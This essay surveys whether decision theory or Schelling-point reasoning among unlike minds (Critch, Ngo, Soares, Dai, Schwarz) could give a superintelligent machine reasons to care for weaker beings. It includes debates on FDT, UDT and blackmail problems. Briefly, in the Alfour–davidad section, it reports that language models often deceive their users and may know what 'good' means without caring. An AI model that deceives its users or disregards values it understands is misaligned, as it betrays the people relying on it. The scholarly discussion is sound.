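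Thompson considers a machine that needs nothing from people, and suggests that people could pay it to limit the harm it does. But they would have to find something that it wanted and couldn't take. He also accepts that his argument is compatible with slavery, although he expects a patient owner to provide food, healthcare and education wherever these raise output. Such an owner would have no reason to feed a slave too ill to work. Even if the economic argument succeeds, it protects productive people but not infants or cows.

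### A pledge before the outcome is known

The replies so far depend on the strong agent having something to gain after it has won. Updateless decision theory allows a different reply. An updateless agent keeps to the policy that looked best before it knew the outcome, so it might share with the loser because it could have been the loser.

Suppose two parties each have an even chance of ending up in control of everything. Each values a share *s* of the total at √*s*, so a quarter of everything is worth half as much as all of it. If the winner keeps everything, each party expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If they both pledge a quarter to the loser, each expects

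$$0.5\sqrt{0.75} + 0.5\sqrt{0.25} \approx 0.68$$

The table shows how other pledges compare, and what happens if each party instead values a share in proportion to its size.

| Share pledged to the loser | Expected value with √*s* | Expected value with *s* |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **1 per cent** | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| **25 per cent** | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| **50 per cent** | 0.71 | 0.50 |

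With the square-root utility function, even a very small pledge is worth making. In the last column, neither party gains from the pledge, because each gives up as much when it wins as it receives when it loses. A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible, and values the last one as much as the first, belongs in this column. The decision theory is the same in both columns, so the generosity depends on the shape of the utility function.

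The pledge must also be mutual. A party that pledges a quarter while the other pledges nothing expects only 0.5 × √0.75 ≈ 0.43. Each therefore needs the other's pledge to depend on its own, either because they reason alike or because they can read each other. This is Soares's condition again, but now the parties only have to meet it before one of them wins, even if the loser is completely helpless afterwards.

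The best pledge shrinks quickly as the parties' chances of winning become unequal. If one party has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the common pledge that is best for it is about 1.2 per cent, which raises its expected value only from 0.9 to about 0.906. If it is certain to win, it should pledge nothing. Cows never had a chance of ruling the universe, so a prior based on realistic chances gives the winner no reason to share with them.

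A similar difficulty affects a proposal to bring disabled people into Gauthier's kind of contract. The philosopher Lawrence Becker suggests social insurance that would provide decent care for anyone who needs it. For this to work, everyone would have to agree to equal premiums from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own condition. But Gauthier's bargainers know who they are, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that those who know they are healthy would see no reason to pay as much as those who are already disabled. It is hard to see how a theory based only on self-interest could require people to choose from behind the veil.

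A superintelligent machine may never have been ignorant in the relevant way. If it came into existence after its makers had already lost control, it would have to honour a pledge it would have made before it existed. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, considers this kind of reasoning the most plausible way for updateless decision theory to produce good treatment of the weak, though he doesn't say it is likely to work. In a passage Ngo quotes, Christiano asks how far back an agent should go. It could use its beliefs from a few years ago, or imagine not yet knowing its own values or basic arithmetic. The formula for expected utility works from any of these starting points and doesn't determine which one to use.

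### Care, cooperation and deference

Ngo also distinguishes three ways of being moral towards another agent. Caring means aiming at the agent's welfare, as the carer understands it. Cooperating means respecting the agent's ability to pursue its own goals, and includes being honest and fair. Deferring means obeying the agent or trusting its judgement.

He thinks care, cooperation and deference each suit a different balance of ability. Care is for those much less capable than we are or unable to decide for themselves, such as infants, animals and future people. Cooperation is for rough equals, and deference is for trustworthy agents more capable than we are. Each can go wrong when applied to the wrong group. Someone who treats equals only with care may end up fighting them, because they have their own ideas about what is good for them and can't be sure of her motives. Cooperation gives poor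 guidance about future people, since we could easily satisfy their goals by creating only people who wanted very little.

Decision theory supports deference, cooperation and care to different degrees. Ngo finds deference the easiest to derive from self-interest, provided the agent fully trusts whoever it defers to. FDT can recover much of cooperation, even between agents that meet only once. His only argument for care is the updateless one, which he regards as a suggestive hint. He says he doesn't know what it would mean to make commitments before having any values.

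Decision theory would therefore help a very powerful machine least with the form of morality it would most need, which is care for weaker minds. Almost everyone it dealt with would be weaker, so it would have few equals to cooperate with and nobody more capable to defer to. In his own ethics, Ngo values the welfare of all present and future agents for its own sake, instead of trying to derive care from something else. He treats the rules of cooperation and deference mainly as means to what he values.

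## Moral norms that very different minds could agree on

Even a machine that gained nothing by caring for weaker minds might be able to work out what other minds would think of its conduct. If beings with almost nothing in common except intelligence would reach the same moral verdicts, an idealised procedure could find those verdicts by reasoning about such beings, without being given human values. Andrew Critch thinks such beings would agree on at least a few simple norms.

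In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch argued that civilisations that can never contact one another would do better to look for norms they could all accept than to imagine bargains with particular partners. He guessed that these norms would include respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a family's home or a national border. His *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) sets out a method for identifying shared norms and introduces it with a puzzle about meeting someone in Paris.

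### Schelling points

Two people have agreed to meet in Paris during the day tomorrow, but the phone network and the internet failed before they could settle where or when. Critch expects most readers to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. Even if the tower is convenient for neither of them, each goes there because he expects the other to, and knows the other expects the same of him. An option that stands out in this way is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate when they can't communicate.

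The two travellers can be fairly confident because the failure is common knowledge, meaning that both know about it, both know that the other knows, and so on. If one of them had lost his phone, he couldn't be sure that the other was guessing.

Confidence also grows with the number of people. Suppose that 60 per cent of visitors would choose the tower and the rest would choose Notre-Dame. One stranger will choose the tower with probability 0.6. The tower will be the more popular choice among eleven strangers with probability 0.75, and among 101 strangers with probability 0.98. Someone who will make the walk only if he is 70 per cent sure of picking the most popular place would stay at home if there were one stranger, but set out if there were eleven or 101. The strangers can make the same calculation, so they are more likely to set out too, which gives everyone more reason to go. Critch calls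 this the Schelling participation effect, and it starts only if people are confident enough to begin with.

A larger group cancels out individual quirks, but it doesn't correct a mistake about what kind of people are in the group. One reader of the essay, a Parisian for most of their life, thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, which contains the point from which France measures its road distances. A tourist who had to meet a hundred Parisians could be very confident about where to go and still be wrong.

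### From meeting places to moral verdicts

For a question *Q* with a fixed list of answers and a population *P*, Critch defines a new question, *S*(*P*, *Q*): which answer to *Q* would members of *P* give most often if each answered separately and it were common knowledge that all of them were trying to give the most common answer? He calls the answer to this new question the Schelling answer to *Q*. For example, if someone asks whether Asia is big, we may wonder what to compare it with, but we can easily guess what people would say if they were all trying to give the same answer.

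The cosmic version of a question is

$$C(Q) = S(G, Q)$$

where *G* contains the members of every plausible kind of intelligent civilisation. They have no landmarks or history in common, so they would have to rely on very general facts, such as what any civilisation needs in order to survive and grow. Critch doesn't suppose that aliens are really playing this game. His claim is about what real beings would say if they were playing it.

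He also restricts the claim to moral judgements that hold other things being equal. "Lying is bad" then means only that lying counts against a plan. This leaves room for exceptions in wars and emergencies, which makes agreement much easier to reach but less useful to an agent that has to choose. Two civilisations could both accept that killing is bad even if one thought it a million times worse than the other did, and a utility function has to specify how much each consideration counts as well as whether it counts for or against a plan.

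### The argument about stealing

Critch's main example is the question "Is stealing good or bad?" He needs a definition that doesn't depend on human customs. Stealing, he proposes, is crossing the resource boundaries of an agent or subsystem that is capable of mutual coordination, without its permission, in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument has five steps:

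1. It is easy to make a case for "stealing is bad". Anything that maintains plans, resources and boundaries needs some of them to stay stable. Even in a single cell, chemical processes have to avoid interfering with one another too much.
2. It is hard to make a case for "stealing is good". If every part of a civilisation had to guard its supplies against every other part, little would be left for anything else. The exceptions either have no separate parts that make plans or change the meaning of "stealing".
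3. This difference is itself easy to notice, so many kinds of minds would notice it.
4. In the Schelling version of the question, everyone is looking for the answer that others will expect. The answer with the short, general argument stands out, and each respondent's confidence in it increases everyone else's.
5. Therefore "bad" is the cosmic Schelling answer.

The first two steps rely partly on natural selection among civilisations. Critch calls a norm scale-invariant if it helps within groups, between groups, and between groups of groups. Civilisations with such norms should tend to grow larger, so their members should make up more of *G*. He gives a similar argument for "mutually beneficial trade is good", and thinks other such arguments would cover lying, killing and healing.

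The method works best for simple questions. Critch guesses that "bad" is the cosmic answer to whether punishing a man for a loving sexual relationship with another man is good or bad. But he is less sure of this, since the question involves concepts of sex and gender that depend on human biology and history.

The last three steps would work for any norm with an obvious argument on one side, so the conclusion depends on the first two. The game has two stable outcomes, everyone saying "bad" and everyone saying "good", because each respondent does best to give the answer they expect from everyone else. An agent that maximises expected utility should say whichever it thinks is more likely to be the majority answer. To work that out, it needs prior beliefs about what other minds find obvious, which a decision theory doesn't supply. In response to the related worry that he is projecting human intuitions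 onto aliens, Critch says his argument relies on what civilisations need to function at all, not on what particular aliens might like.

### Recognising, endorsing and following a norm

A civilisation can recognise that "stealing is bad" is the Schelling answer without endorsing the norm, or endorse the norm without following it. Critch imagines a norm, "X is good", that 1 per cent of the cosmic population follow and benefit from slightly. The other 99 per cent have no norm about X, and almost nobody thinks X is bad. "X is good" could still be the Schelling answer if its advantages were easy to work out.

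Critch also knew communities in which "bad" was clearly the Schelling answer to whether premarital sex is good or bad, even though most people were having it. Many readers will think this norm was mistaken. An answer can therefore be the Schelling answer without being right, and Critch says that "Schelling-good" doesn't mean "good".

### When the simple reasons are misleading

The Schelling answer can also be hard to work out. Critch describes a population that divides as follows on some question.

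| Share of the population | Direct answer | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| **10 per cent** | Good | Simple |
| **20 per cent** | Bad | Simple |
| **70 per cent** | Good | Complex |

In all, 80 per cent of civilisations think the answer is "good". If they know this about one another, "good" should also be the Schelling answer. But a civilisation that can't follow the complex reason will see only the simple ones, which favour "bad" by two to one, so it may guess wrongly. Critch suggests that more successful civilisations may be better at understanding difficult reasons, which would favour "good", but he doesn't think this settles the matter.

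Each member of the 70 per cent might also think that the complex reason was too difficult for most others. They would then say "bad" when trying to match everyone else, and "bad" would become the Schelling answer even though four fifths of the population believed the opposite. Unlimited computing power wouldn't protect an idealised procedure from this. The procedure could easily follow the complex reason, but it would still have to estimate how many others had followed it and how many they thought had done so.

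Critch argues that every such question still has an answer, unless the responses split exactly in half. Being unable to tell which side is larger isn't evidence that the two sides are equal.

### Whether unlike minds would ask about stealing

Wei Dai objected in a comment on Critch's essay that stealing may not be an important category for other minds. When he uses AI agents to write software, he regularly shuts them down and takes back the resources he gave them, and they do the same to agents of their own. He imagines a civilisation that took over its planet by conquest or threats and consists entirely of agents serving one central superintelligence. Such a civilisation might think that stealing is good because asking permission wastes resources, or might never consider the matter. Dai suspects that humans care about stealing because they can't give everyone the same values or create loyal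 agents to make full use of whatever they seize.

Critch replied that if Dai intervened after more than half of the tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time), it would make more sense to count Dai and the program as a single agent, and taking something from part of oneself isn't stealing. He also said the example came from his work on a mathematical description of the boundary between an agent and its environment, not from the fact that humans care about stealing. He had noticed that agents last only where others tend to respect their boundaries, and "stealing" was the nearest English word for taking something across such a boundary.

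Critch added that his claim doesn't require real civilisations to care about the question. This defends his definition against the objection but weakens his result. He accepts that "it's good to eat uranium in applesauce on Tuesdays" is a norm too, though nobody follows it. A procedure that can compute the Schelling answer to any question still needs to be given a list of the questions that matter, and civilisations with different concepts could compile very different lists.

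Another worry is that the definition already contains the answer, since almost anyone would object to something that violates permission and upsets expectations. Critch largely accepts this. He wanted the first steps to be nearly obvious, and thinks the new part is the reasoning about what others will recognise.

The definition also leaves out some of the minds that most need protection. It covers only victims capable of mutual coordination, so taking from an infant or a cow may not count as stealing. Critch also deliberately excludes predation and parasitism when they follow a stable pattern that everyone expects. By the same reasoning, a landlord who always took half of the harvest might not be stealing from his tenants. Excluding such cases makes the norm easier to agree on, but it also excludes much of what people dispute about exploitation.

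### Insiders and outsiders

Many human societies have condemned stealing from their own members but allowed stealing from foreigners. One commenter argued that such a society would find Critch's question unnatural. If the question were split in two, the society could agree that stealing from insiders is bad but insist that stealing from outsiders is good.

Critch answers that groups are themselves members of larger groups. Two tribes that rob each other weaken the nation they could form, just as two thieves weaken a tribe, so the original argument also applies at the next level. A society that robs foreigners could follow this reasoning and recognise the Schelling answer, even if it kept robbing them. He concedes that the answer to whether it is *better* to steal from outsiders than from insiders might be yes, perhaps because people deal with outsiders less often.

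This reply works only if the larger group exists, or is at least possible. Commenters pointed out that laws are harder to enforce between nations than between neighbours, and that there may be no selection for good conduct between civilisations that can never affect one another. The argument also gives no reason to avoid theft to a civilisation that has absorbed all its rivals and expects to meet no others, because it will never belong to a larger group that its thefts could weaken.

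### Choosing the population

The Schelling answer to a question depends on who is answering, as the Parisian's choice of Notre-Dame shows. Critch includes all sorts of civilisations in *G*, but he gives successful ones more influence because they have more members. The commenter who raised the problem of outsiders thought this neglected bacteria and single agents that have consumed their whole planet. If we counted by resources instead of members, such agents might have a large share of the vote and little interest in property rights.

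To make the choice of population less arbitrary, Critch suggests starting with any broad population *D*, asking each member which population it would have chosen, and averaging the answers to get a new population *D*′. This repeats with *D*′ and each population after it. If the populations converge, the final one is a kind of compromise. Critch thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would be the Schelling answer at every stage, provided nobody chose *D* to produce a particular result.

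Another commenter worried that this process would favour solipsists, here meaning agents who think that the population consists only of themselves. Suppose that half of *D* are solipsists and the other half always say that the population is half solipsists. The solipsists' share then rises to 75 per cent in *D*′, 87.5 per cent in the next round and over 99.9 per cent after ten rounds. Starting with fewer solipsists would only delay this, because they never vote for anyone else.

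Critch replied that solipsism is bad for a civilisation, whose members do better if they know that others exist and are useful. That is a reason to expect few solipsists at the start, but the averaging does not depend on how successful anyone is. We could adjust for success in every round, but somebody would have to decide what counts as success, and that decision could determine the final population.

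### From recognising a norm to following it

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, asked in the comments why he should follow cosmic Schelling morality. He wanted to act on his own considered moral views, and suspected that the cosmic Schelling answer would be that he should. Critch found this reasonable, and claims only that Schelling answers are one thing a person should consider. He says that the gap between "is" and "ought" remains. He doesn't assume moral realism, although the Schelling answer is the same whichever member of the population we ask.

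Critch argues that nearly any agent with goals can benefit from coordination. An agent that follows simple, widely recognisable norms will have more potential partners and fewer conflicts. A civilisation that follows them may look to others like a promising partner rather than a threat to contain. Critch also thinks it reasonably likely that someone outside our world created it and is watching how we behave.

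These are strategic reasons, so they weaken as an agent's bargaining power grows. Critch says Schelling norms won't automatically control AI systems, any more than they control people. He had made much the same point about acausal norms in 2023.

A commenter tested the idea by asking whether it is good or bad to exclude powerless minds from moral consideration and exploit them without limit. The commenter guessed that the cosmic answer was "good". Critch guessed "bad", though with less confidence than about stealing. He reasoned that sentient beings would like a kind of cosmic insurance in case they become powerless one day, so they would want a norm of mercy and would expect others to want it.

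This resembles the pledge two rivals might make before they know which will win, except that a pledge has to benefit the party who makes it, while a Schelling answer only needs majority support. A ruler with no fear of losing power could therefore still recognise mercy as the Schelling answer, but this wouldn't give him a reason to be merciful. The commenter also observed that no powerful outsiders have arrived to make humans treat animals better. Critch replied that a norm doesn't have to be enforced to be the Schelling answer, and that aliens who meet our descendants may judge us by how we treated other sentient beings.

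### Learning what is good from human writing

Some researchers think AI systems have already found a concept of good that very different minds would share. *Dialogue* (2026) records a disagreement about this between Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects aimed at slowing AI development, and the researcher known as davidad, who directs a programme on safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British research funding agency.

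The question was whether good is a natural abstraction, a concept that many kinds of minds would form because of how the world is, as they might form the concept of a tree. According to davidad, language models came to understand such a concept sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks the most efficient way to make a model capable is to have it learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and find more coherent versions of them.

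Alfour thinks that no human or machine has found a natural concept of good. If one had, we should be able to say which constitutions are better, or what to do about abortion and the genetic selection of embryos. He finds that models give contradictory answers depending on how people phrase the question, and often deceive their users.

The two compared morality with calculating integrals, which requires many unrelated tricks even though the concept is simple. They expected aliens to have mostly the same tricks. Alfour said that if morality were like this, we would have an agreed definition of it and whole classes of solved problems. His opponent answered that people could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral, and that rights to life and property may be similar early solutions in morality. Alfour replied that these rights come with so many qualifications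 that we evidently don't understand them.

The evidence for davidad's view is hard to assess. He says that his confidence returned largely through talking to language models, and that standard tests capture the concept badly. Alfour objects that long conversations with a model change a person's own sense of what is right. They partly agree on deception. Davidad accepts that models still deceive people, but he argues that a model can learn a concept without acting on it reliably, just as a student who understands calculus can still make mistakes in an exam. A commenter on the debate worried that a model may know what "good" means and not care.

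Vals and davidad discussed what this concept might be in a second conversation, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026). Davidad's theory, which is close to Critch's, is that minds throughout a vast multiverse can form coalitions without communicating, and that the good is whatever the largest coalition would settle on as a Schelling point. He expects the result to favour arrangements that benefit all parties, since nobody can invade a universe they can't reach. One reader called the theory a "promissory note" because it doesn't yet explain how to define the largest coalition or whether that coalition's preferences are compatible with human flourishing.

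If the theory were right, what is good wouldn't depend on human values. But davidad thinks it's crucial that current models read human literature before they start to pursue goals. He contrasts them with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, and describes such systems as cold and amoral. He also thinks people need to direct a model's attention to the right patterns in what it has read, for instance with a written constitution.

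A language model that behaved well for these reasons would have learned its values from data, with human guidance about which data to follow. This could be a good way to build a machine, but it wouldn't show that an idealised procedure could reach the same values by reasoning alone. Agreement among many language models wouldn't show this either, because they have all learned from much of the same human writing.

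## Whether one decision procedure can be shown to be right

Anyone who hopes that an idealised procedure could find good norms by reasoning assumes that someone can first justify the procedure itself, which nobody has done yet. Decision theorists still disagree about Newcomb's problem and about what would settle the disagreement. Soares and Fallenstein use two stories about blackmail to argue that neither of the two standard theories can be the idealised procedure.

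### Two blackmail problems

In both stories, an artificial agent has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher known for his honesty has its source code and can predict perfectly what it will do.

In Evidential Blackmail, an agent has invested in a company and believes there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal there, which would cost the agent 150 million dollars. A researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. He then writes to the agent to ask for 100 million dollars, but only if there is no scandal and he predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and he predicts that it won't. He explains this rule in the letter but doesn't reveal which case holds.

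An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) pays because, given the letter, paying means that there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing means that there is one and it loses $150 million. The mistake is to count the absence of a scandal as a benefit of paying. Paying is evidence that the company is sound, but doesn't make it sound. The table shows what each policy costs, in millions of dollars.

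| Policy | No scandal (99.6 per cent) | Scandal (0.4 per cent) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay if asked** | Letter arrives, loses 100 | No letter, loses 150 | 100.2 |
| **Refuse if asked** | No letter, loses 0 | Letter arrives, loses 150 | 0.6 |

An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) refuses to pay, because paying can't prevent the scandal. CDT does worse in Counterfactual Blackmail. Here the researcher has a computer virus that will cost him and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent sends him $100 million within a day. He will release the virus only if he is quite sure the agent will pay.

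Once the virus has been released, a CDT agent compares a loss of 100 million with a loss of 150 million and pays. The researcher can predict this, so he releases the virus. If the agent had been certain to refuse, the researcher would never have released it. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the CDT agent's mistake is to take the release as given, although it depended on what the agent would do. An updateless agent chooses the best policy for the whole situation, which is to refuse.

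Many philosophers reject this second verdict. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single payment of one dollar to a blackmailer. He thinks she should obviously pay, since she can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He adds that neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

### Winning

Supporters of functional decision theory (FDT) often argue that its followers end up with more utility. But no procedure gets the best results everywhere. An eccentric could give 100 dollars to everyone who had never used FDT, and FDT's followers could do nothing to get the money. Most people would dismiss this problem as unfair, but it is hard to say exactly which problems are fair.

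In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, Skalse (2021) constructs, for any decision theory X, a problem that X handles worse than some other theory does. A person may take one of two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it in this problem, and otherwise contains $2,000. The person knows all this.

If X recommends the transparent box, its followers get 1,000 dollars, while anyone who takes the other box gets 2,000. If X recommends the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes the other box gets 1,000. If X permits either, the opaque box is empty, so a theory that requires taking the transparent one does at least as well as X and sometimes better.

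This problem is harder to dismiss than the eccentric's gift because whoever sets it up doesn't need to know which theory the person follows. Everyone faces the same boxes with the same contents, and what they get depends only on which box they take. A causal theorist therefore can't complain, as she might about Newcomb's problem, that other people were offered better options.

Skalse considers two replies. The first is that X's followers face a different problem from other people, because knowing which theory they follow gives them different beliefs about what they will do. But this reasoning would also rule out some comparisons in Newcomb's problem, where an agent who can predict her own choice can work out what is in the box. The second is that X is right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. The rational choice would then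 depend on which theory a person already followed, and Skalse doesn't see how to make sense of this.

*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* makes a similar argument about a game between two players. (LDT, or logical decision theory, is a name for the family that includes FDT and UDT.) Each player names a positive whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, both get what they named, and otherwise they get nothing. Compare any agent with a rock that has "9" painted on it:

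- If the agent always names 1 against the rock, consider the problem of playing against this agent. The rock gets 9, but a copy of the agent can expect at most 5.
- If the agent sometimes names more than 1 against the rock, consider the problem of playing against the rock. The agent gets less than 1 on average, but a rock with "1" painted on it always gets 1.

One commenter objected that the first problem is unfair because the payoffs depend on how a player reaches its choice as well as on the choice itself. The agent gives in to a real rock but might punish a player that had deliberately turned itself into one. The essay's author replied that playing against a copy of oneself is a reasonable problem. Defenders of FDT can hardly disagree, because the Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin is one of their main examples.

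Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar weakness in UDT. In their version of the game, a human player who knows only that UDT is very good at prediction writes down 9. The UDT agent predicts this and writes down 1, so it does worse than the human because it is better at prediction.

Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to fair problems, which they define as those where the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it covers every correlation, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it covers only what the agent causes, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. FDT does best only if we count the dependences that FDT counts, and the theories disagree about which dependences to count.

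The result also depends on when we start counting. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, but over a lifetime those known to refuse may do better because they face fewer blackmailers.

### Coherence

Another approach is to look for agents that fail by their own standards. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.6 chance of rain tomorrow and also a 0.6 chance of no rain. She will pay 60 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that is worth a dollar if it doesn't. She has spent $1.20 and will get back $1, whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss like this is called a Dutch book. Two kinds of theorem also support expected utility theory. Representation theorems, such as Savage's, derive probabilities and utilities from consistent choices, and "complete class" theorems identify the strategies that no alternative beats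 in every case.

In *Winning isn't enough*, Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton explain how little these arguments establish. An agent whose choices fit no combination of probabilities and utilities is disposed to act in ways that are certain to leave it worse off than it could be. But the arguments don't determine which probabilities or utilities it should have. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that it will rain in the Sahara tomorrow, and 1 per cent sure that it won't, is as safe from a Dutch book as a meteorologist, and so is a consistent sadist.

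The theorems don't require an agent to have exact probabilities. Someone might put the chance of an event between 0.2 and 0.7 and refuse to be more precise. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention a rule for choosing among plans that protects such a person from certain losses.

Other theorems show that agents who try various strategies and keep the ones that work will do about as well as possible in the long run. But these theorems assume that an agent can always try again and can see how well it has done. Someone trying to prevent an AI catastrophe may get only one chance, and can't learn from earlier catastrophes of the same kind.

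DiGiovanni and Clifton conclude that we also need principles we accept for their own sake, such as Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses. They compare choosing these principles to reflecting on ethics, and don't assume that one set is objectively correct. If they are right, an idealised procedure would need some normative assumptions before anyone's interests were considered. These needn't be moral, but neither good results nor consistency could fully justify them.

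Coherence doesn't settle the dispute between CDT and FDT either. James Joyce proved a representation theorem for CDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim that it can be adapted to FDT. Schwarz doubts this. Joyce's theorem requires that when we suppose an agent performs an act, the act happens in the supposed situation. But if we suppose that FDT recommends refusing to pay blackmail, the likely result is that nobody blackmails the agent, so the agent never has a demand to refuse.

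### Self-endorsement

Another possible test of a decision procedure is whether an agent that could rewrite itself would keep it. CDT fails this test, because a CDT agent that expects to be copied would rather become one that cooperates with its copies. Further work on decision theory might then seem unnecessary, since a machine that started with CDT could correct the theory itself.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) would not correct its decision procedure enough, even if it could rewrite its own code. At any given time, CDT recommends adopting whatever policy would have the best effects from then on. The new procedure would therefore handle predictions made from the agent's code after the change, because the change can affect them, but not predictions made from an older copy of the code.

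They illustrate this with Retro Blackmail, in which the researcher obtains the agent's original code before the agent can rewrite itself. He uses the code to predict whether the agent will rewrite itself to refuse all demands, and leaves it alone if he predicts that it will. But the CDT agent thinks that the researcher's simulation of it chooses independently. If the simulation pays, the virus will arrive anyway, and the agent would rather lose 100 million dollars than 150 million, so it doesn't commit to refusing. If it is sure that the simulation won't commit either, it would even pay up to 49 million dollars to stop anyone from installing the commitment in it.

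A CDT agent would replace its procedure with one that has the same flaw, and would then have no reason to correct the flaw. An agent's willingness to keep its procedure is therefore weak evidence that the procedure is good. An agent would also keep a bad procedure that forbade all changes to itself.

An agent faces another difficulty if it will build a successor only when it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe, and the successor will act only when it can prove the same thing from the same axioms. To approve the successor, the agent needs to know that whatever those axioms prove about safety is true. By Löb's theorem, the axioms can't prove this about themselves in general. The agent could approve a successor that used weaker axioms, but that successor would need a successor with still weaker axioms, and so on. People trust arithmetic without such a proof, and an idealised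 procedure could trust its axioms in the same way, but that trust would be one more assumption.

Researchers call a result that overcomes this problem a tiling theorem, because each agent can approve a successor like itself, as one tile follows another. *Coherent Care* is part of ongoing work towards such a theorem. It argues that sceptics of UDT are missing something important, but doesn't claim that UDT is perfect.

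### Supposing the impossible

The main objection to FDT is that it may not give definite advice, because it relies on logical counterfactuals, which nobody has defined satisfactorily. Each time an FDT agent considers an act it won't choose, it supposes something mathematically false. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics everything follows from a falsehood. So if FDT recommends one box, "if FDT recommended two boxes, box B would be empty" and "if FDT recommended two boxes, box B would contain a million" are both true.

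Soares and Fallenstein discuss this problem themselves. One version of UDT searches for proofs that a policy leads to a good outcome. Suppose it examines a trivial program that can only output "Low". That output is worth 1, while "Medium" would be worth 2 and "High" 3. UDT can prove that the program doesn't output "Medium", so it can also prove that if the program did, the result would be worth 3. It may then recommend "Medium" as the best choice.

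They have a partial answer. This version of UDT can't make that mistake about its own choice. If it proved that it would not choose some policy, it would judge that policy best and choose it, which would contradict the proof. But this doesn't explain what would have happened if another program had given a different output, and their version works only where it can find proofs of what each policy leads to.

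A related objection is that there may be no fact about which systems run the same algorithm. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. The foreign calculator computes something different if the sign means the same there as here, but if people there put the sign on positive numbers instead of negative ones, it computes the same thing and writes it differently. MacAskill argues that nothing in the two machines determines which description is correct.

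A defender of FDT who replied to the essay thinks proofs can supply some of the missing connections. If two programs differ only in a systematic translation, we may be able to prove that the translation never changes what they do. A player in a red room can then infer that a twin in a blue room will make the same choice. This answers the objection where such a proof exists, but doesn't tell us how much a stranger's choice depends on ours.

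### Left or Right

Even where FDT's advice is clear, critics find some of it absurd. In one of MacAskill's cases, a person must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, while taking Right costs 100 dollars. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left if she expected the person to take Right, and otherwise put nothing there. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The person can see the bomb and will never meet another agent.

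FDT recommends Left. People who would take Left even after reading the note burn to death in one case in 10<sup>24</sup> and otherwise lose nothing, while those who take Right always lose 100 dollars. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. The objection in the critical essay that quotes this case is that the policy's advantage is irrelevant to someone who can see the bomb.

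Some defenders reply that the person can't be sure she isn't the predictor's simulation, whose choice determines where the bomb goes. The critical essay answers that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, and that a selfish simulation would have no reason to protect the real person anyway. The defender mentioned above accepts that FDT doesn't suit an agent who cares only about whichever copy it happens to be, but says he isn't selfish in this way.

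In Schwarz's own example, a man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends that he have a child. A CDT agent in his position would stay childless and be happier. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* continues a long exchange about this case. Heighn, who defends FDT, says that the example is unfair because it punishes people for following FDT, whatever FDT recommends. The critic replies that these people could follow CDT instead.

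### Wei Dai's open problems

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, has become less confident that it is on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he suggests that the theory's main achievement may be that it revealed new problems. One is that logical counterfactuals have no definition. Another is that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code. People can't, so it is unclear how they should reason about their correlations with others.

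A third problem concerns values that refer to oneself. Suppose a selfish woman will be copied tonight, and tomorrow the first copy can give up 1 unit of benefit so that the second gets 2. Today she may want this, since she could wake up as either copy. Tomorrow the first copy will know which one she is and want to keep her 1 unit. UDT avoids this conflict by ranking whole histories of the world, but such a ranking cannot include a preference about "me". People seem to have such preferences, and a theory that leaves them out does not establish how a selfish agent should treat others.

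Dai also describes a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents whom nobody can identify. Random pairs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma. If 90 per cent are UDT agents and they cooperate, each UDT agent can expect 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If everyone defected, each would get only 1. Each CDT agent, however, can expect 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. A CDT agent would not want to become a UDT agent in this population, so Dai doubts that UDT is a clear improvement. One could reply that CDT agents do well only because others mistake them for cooperators, as undetected cheats do under any theory.

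### Reasons and verdicts

Much of this debate consists of describing a case, announcing what a sensible person would do and rejecting any theory that implies otherwise. DiGiovanni (2026) objects to this method in *How to not do decision theory backwards*. To say that we should choose an act is to say that there are good reasons for it, so a feeling that we should choose it can only help us find those reasons and can't be one of them.

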